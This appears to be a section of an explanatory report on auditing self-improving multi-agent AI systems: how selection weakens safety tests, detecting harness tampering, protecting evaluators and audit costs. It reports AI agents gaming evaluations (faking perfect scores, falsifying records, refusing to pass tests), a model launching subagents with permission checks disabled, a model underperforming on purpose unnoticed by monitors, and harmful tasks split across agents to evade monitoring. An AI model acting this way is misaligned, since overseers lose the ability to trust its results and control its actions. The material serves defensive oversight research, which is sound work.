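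Suppose 20 variants all cause harm in 1% of jobs, and a developer runs each one 300 times. The chance that at least one has a perfect record is 63%. If the developer picks that variant because of its record, the record no longer shows that its harm rate is below 1%. The developer would have to test it on new trials.

### How selection weakens a safety test

Suppose a developer has 1,000 variants, of which 50 have a dangerous flaw. A safety test removes 40 of the flawed variants and none of the sound ones. Of the 960 that remain, 10, or about 1%, are flawed, so a variant picked at random would almost certainly be sound.

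But the developer keeps the top scorer, and the flaw may help a variant score well, as skipping slow tests did. If a flawed variant is ten times as likely as a sound one to be the top scorer, the probability that the kept variant is flawed is:

(10 × 10) / (10 × 10 + 950) = 100 / 1,050 = 9.5%

Without the test, the probability would be 500 / 1,450 = 34%, so the test helps a lot. But 9.5% is still almost twice the 5% chance that a variant picked at random from the original 1,000 is flawed, so a test that catches 80% of flawed variants does not fully cancel the effect of selecting the top scorer.

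Repeating the same test may not help, because the 10 remaining flaws are the ones it misses. If the developer then breeds the next population from a flawed winner, most of its copies will have the flaw and pass the test too. Fewer teams may fail the test in each round while the proportion of flawed teams rises.

### Three ways to use a safety test

A developer can use a safety test as a gate, include its result in the score, or keep it out of selection altogether.

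| | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate** | Removes every variant that fails, however well it scores | Selection favors flaws that the test misses |
| **Part of the score** | Rewards gradual improvements in safety | A high capability score can make up for a failed test |
| **Held-out check** | Gives an estimate that selection hasn't distorted | Doesn't make the teams safer by itself |

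In the example of the 1,000 variants, only teams that pass the test can be selected. If passing instead added, say, five points to a team's score, a sound team that repairs 25 bugs would score 30 and lose to a flawed team that repairs 31 and fails the test. A larger bonus for passing would fix this case but increase the incentive to exploit the test, as AgentBreeder's scaffolds exploited theirs by refusing to answer.

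A held-out test can catch flaws that the gate missed. Suppose this test also detects 80% of flaws and misses flaws independently of the gate. If the selected variant passes it, the chance that the variant is flawed falls from 9.5% to about 2%. The held-out test adds nothing if it misses the same flaws as the gate.

The result of the held-out check must not influence the search. If the developer responds to a failure by trying the runner-up, then the next team, until one passes, the check has become another selection step. The financial-agent study used software that raised an error if anyone requested the final tests before all the evolved versions were frozen. Xu also kept the final tasks separate and added the reference answers and grading tests only after the agent had finished working.

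### Finding tampering in recorded changes

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (September 2026), Wang, Zhang and Shao tested whether language models can find harmful edits in the history of a search. They use "harness" to mean the code around a model. Tampering includes changes that make a variant look better without making it more capable, such as replacing its measured accuracy with a perfect score. It also includes breaking other requirements, such as by using data without permission or leaving required results out of a record.

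The researchers classify each case of tampering by where it occurs and what it violates. Tampering can affect how a variant runs, how the system evaluates it, which variants survive, what goes into the records, or what later variants receive. The seven possible violations include invalid measurements, false records and unauthorized access by the agent. Intent isn't part of the definition, so an honest programming mistake can count as tampering.

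Real changes have no reliable labels, so the researchers added edits to recorded changes from three systems. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the edits in pairs. In each pair, one edit tampered with the system and the other was harmless but had the same apparent purpose and location. The auditing models had to find the tampering among all the other changes.

| Auditing model | Tampering found | Harmless counterparts flagged | Cost of the whole test |
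|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| **Gemini 3.7 Flash** | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| **Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for this task** | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

The trained Qwen model found most of the tampering only because it flagged almost everything. The best auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly identified the type of violation for only 61% of the tampering edits.

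Wang and colleagues then used Luna to audit published records of five systems. ADAS searches for better scaffolds, AFlow rewrites workflows, and DGM evolves coding agents that modify their own code. HyperAgents also lets the agents revise the part of their code that proposes improvements. ScientistOne is a research system that changes its workspace but doesn't evolve its own harness.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Average findings in the final best agent's lineage |
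|---|---|---|
| **ADAS** | 84.6% | Unknown |
| **HyperAgents** | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| **DGM** | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| **ScientistOne** | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| **AFlow** | 18.3% | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten rounds were still in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds. The published records for ADAS didn't contain enough information to reconstruct the lineage, so nobody could tell which findings its best agent had inherited.

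These percentages count what one model flagged, not confirmed tampering. Luna flagged 6.3% of the harmless counterparts. If each clean round contained ten such edits and the errors were independent, Luna would raise at least one false alarm in 48% of them. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms, because the researchers designed the harmless counterparts to resemble tampering. Luna also missed a quarter of the inserted cases of tampering. The audit is good evidence that these systems need checking, but it can't show how often they tamper. It also covers evolving agents and workflows, not teams selected as whole groups.

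### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

If the search can change the evaluator, it can raise scores without improving the team's performance. In the Berkeley experiment, the agents that reported failures were part of the evolving team, so deleting them could improve the score. The search can also change the coding team's tester, but the developer's hidden tests stay outside the team.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the argument formally for programs that can rewrite all of their own code. If a safety rule is part of that code, some sequence of changes can remove it. An evaluator might block such changes, but if it is part of the same code, another sequence can remove the evaluator first. An unconditional rule therefore has to be stored where the program has no write permission. The proof shows that removal is possible but doesn't show how likely it is.

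*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent built this way. The program grades solutions in a separate sandbox and never relies on the agent's report of what it ran. Before grading, it rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a protected file. It also holds unusually large improvements for review, which is sensible because an edit that exploits a flaw in the scoring can produce such a jump.

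Protecting the evaluator doesn't prevent every kind of tampering. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the agents couldn't edit the evaluator, the task data or, in the main experiments, the method for choosing parents. Yet Luna flagged nearly three-quarters of the rounds, and most findings concerned evaluation. The agents could still change other code, and their own tests and records may have become misleading even though they couldn't edit the official score.

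A protected evaluator can also miss problems. For example, write-protecting the hidden tests wouldn't stop them from favoring a tester that skips slow tests.

### When a changed team needs a new audit

Adding one sentence about acceptance raised cheating among Vaid's agents from 7% to about a third, so a developer can't judge an edit's effect by its length. The table gives one possible schedule.

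| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| **One agent's prompt or skills** | A short safety test of the whole team |
| **Members, leader, message routes or shared memory** | All team-level safety tests |
| **Tools or permissions** | All team-level tests, plus approval by someone outside the search |
| **The underlying model** | The full audit, including tests for rare harms |
| **The evaluator** | Scores for saved teams, using both versions |
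| **The environment or its rules** | Tests of the current team and any archived teams that could return |

Gong and colleagues likewise recommend stronger checks for changes that last longer, affect shared parts or alter the update process itself. They also warn that individually safe changes may be unsafe together. For example, a new message route might be harmless until another edit allows the receiving agent to send files outside the company. The developer should therefore repeat the full audit from time to time, even if every recent edit was small.

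*Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) recommends recording where each lasting change came from, what it affects and how to undo it. The developer should then test the change in a parallel copy of the system before adopting it. Undoing a faulty change may not be enough, because later versions may have copied its effects into their skills or notes. The lineage shows which later versions need testing.

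### Team-level tests in system cards

AI companies publish *system cards* that describe how they tested a new model. In August 2026, Anderson found very few tests of groups in these cards. Claude Opus 5's card had some basic tests of multi-agent capability, and the only other example was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists its multi-agent tests, including a team version of a programming benchmark, under capabilities. The chapter on agentic safety covers malicious use and hidden instructions in the material that agents read. Anthropic did find a multi-agent safety problem while monitoring internal use: in very rare cases, the model started subagents with permission checks turned off. This and other ways of getting around controls occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored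 outputs. A few hundred tests before release would probably have missed a problem this rare.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it. It also describes monitoring of complete runs, including written reasoning. Monitoring individual runs may not be enough for teams. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues in which such monitoring failed when someone split a harmful task among several agents.

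Companies also publish separate studies of AI teams. Researchers at Anthropic had groups of agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game, and varied the model, the number of agents and the instructions. Anderson describes a related experiment in which agents with conflicting goals worked on the same code and sometimes sabotaged one another.

Even a thorough system card can't cover every team that customers build from a model. A search over scaffolds produces new combinations of prompts, permissions and message routes after the card comes out, so the developer who runs the search has to test them.

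### What auditing costs

Having a model read the changes is much cheaper than testing the teams. In the tampering study, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 14 cents per sample, and Luna cost less than half a cent. The hypothetical coding search creates 15 new variants per round, or 750 in 50 rounds. At the same prices, Sol could read all 750 changes for about $100 and Luna for about $3. Larger changes would cost more, and people would have to investigate the alarms. If each change contained one harmless edit that resembled tampering, Sol would flag about 70 of the 750.

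Running each of the 750 variants 300 times to look for rare harms would take 225,000 runs. A developer could avoid most of these runs by having a model read every change, testing the survivors briefly, and reserving the full 300 runs for teams that might go into use. The rejected variants need only enough testing to estimate whether selection is raising the risk.

Even a small gate can use more compute than the learning it checks. AGORA runs 40 sessions for each check of a revised team, after only 17 or 20 training tasks. A gate with 160 problems would take 320 sessions. Oversight also uses compute after release. OpenAI uses tools to monitor all of GPT-6 Astra's work for misaligned behavior and says this has a "significant compute cost".

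### Why testing the final team isn't enough

Selection of AI teams is easier to audit than selection among animals. With good records, an AI developer can read the changes between two generations, bring back a rejected team or rerun an earlier generation under a different scoring rule, which a hen breeder can't do. The developer also controls the evaluator and can stop the search when something looks wrong.

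Outcome tests are still necessary because nobody can predict everything a team will do from its code. But they can't establish safety by themselves, even with a large budget. Zhang and colleagues' edited programs passed every test until someone could revoke a permission in a new way. Gong and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered, so nobody can tell what share a set of tests has found. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform in an evaluation, the model could do so without its monitors noticing.

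Recorded messages can omit the reasoning behind a decision, and even a complete log may not show which member caused a failure. Still, records let an auditor look for problems before they cause harm. If an edit removes a permission check that matters in one job out of 10,000, tests of the final team will probably miss the problem, but the record of changes shows the deletion from the day the search made it.
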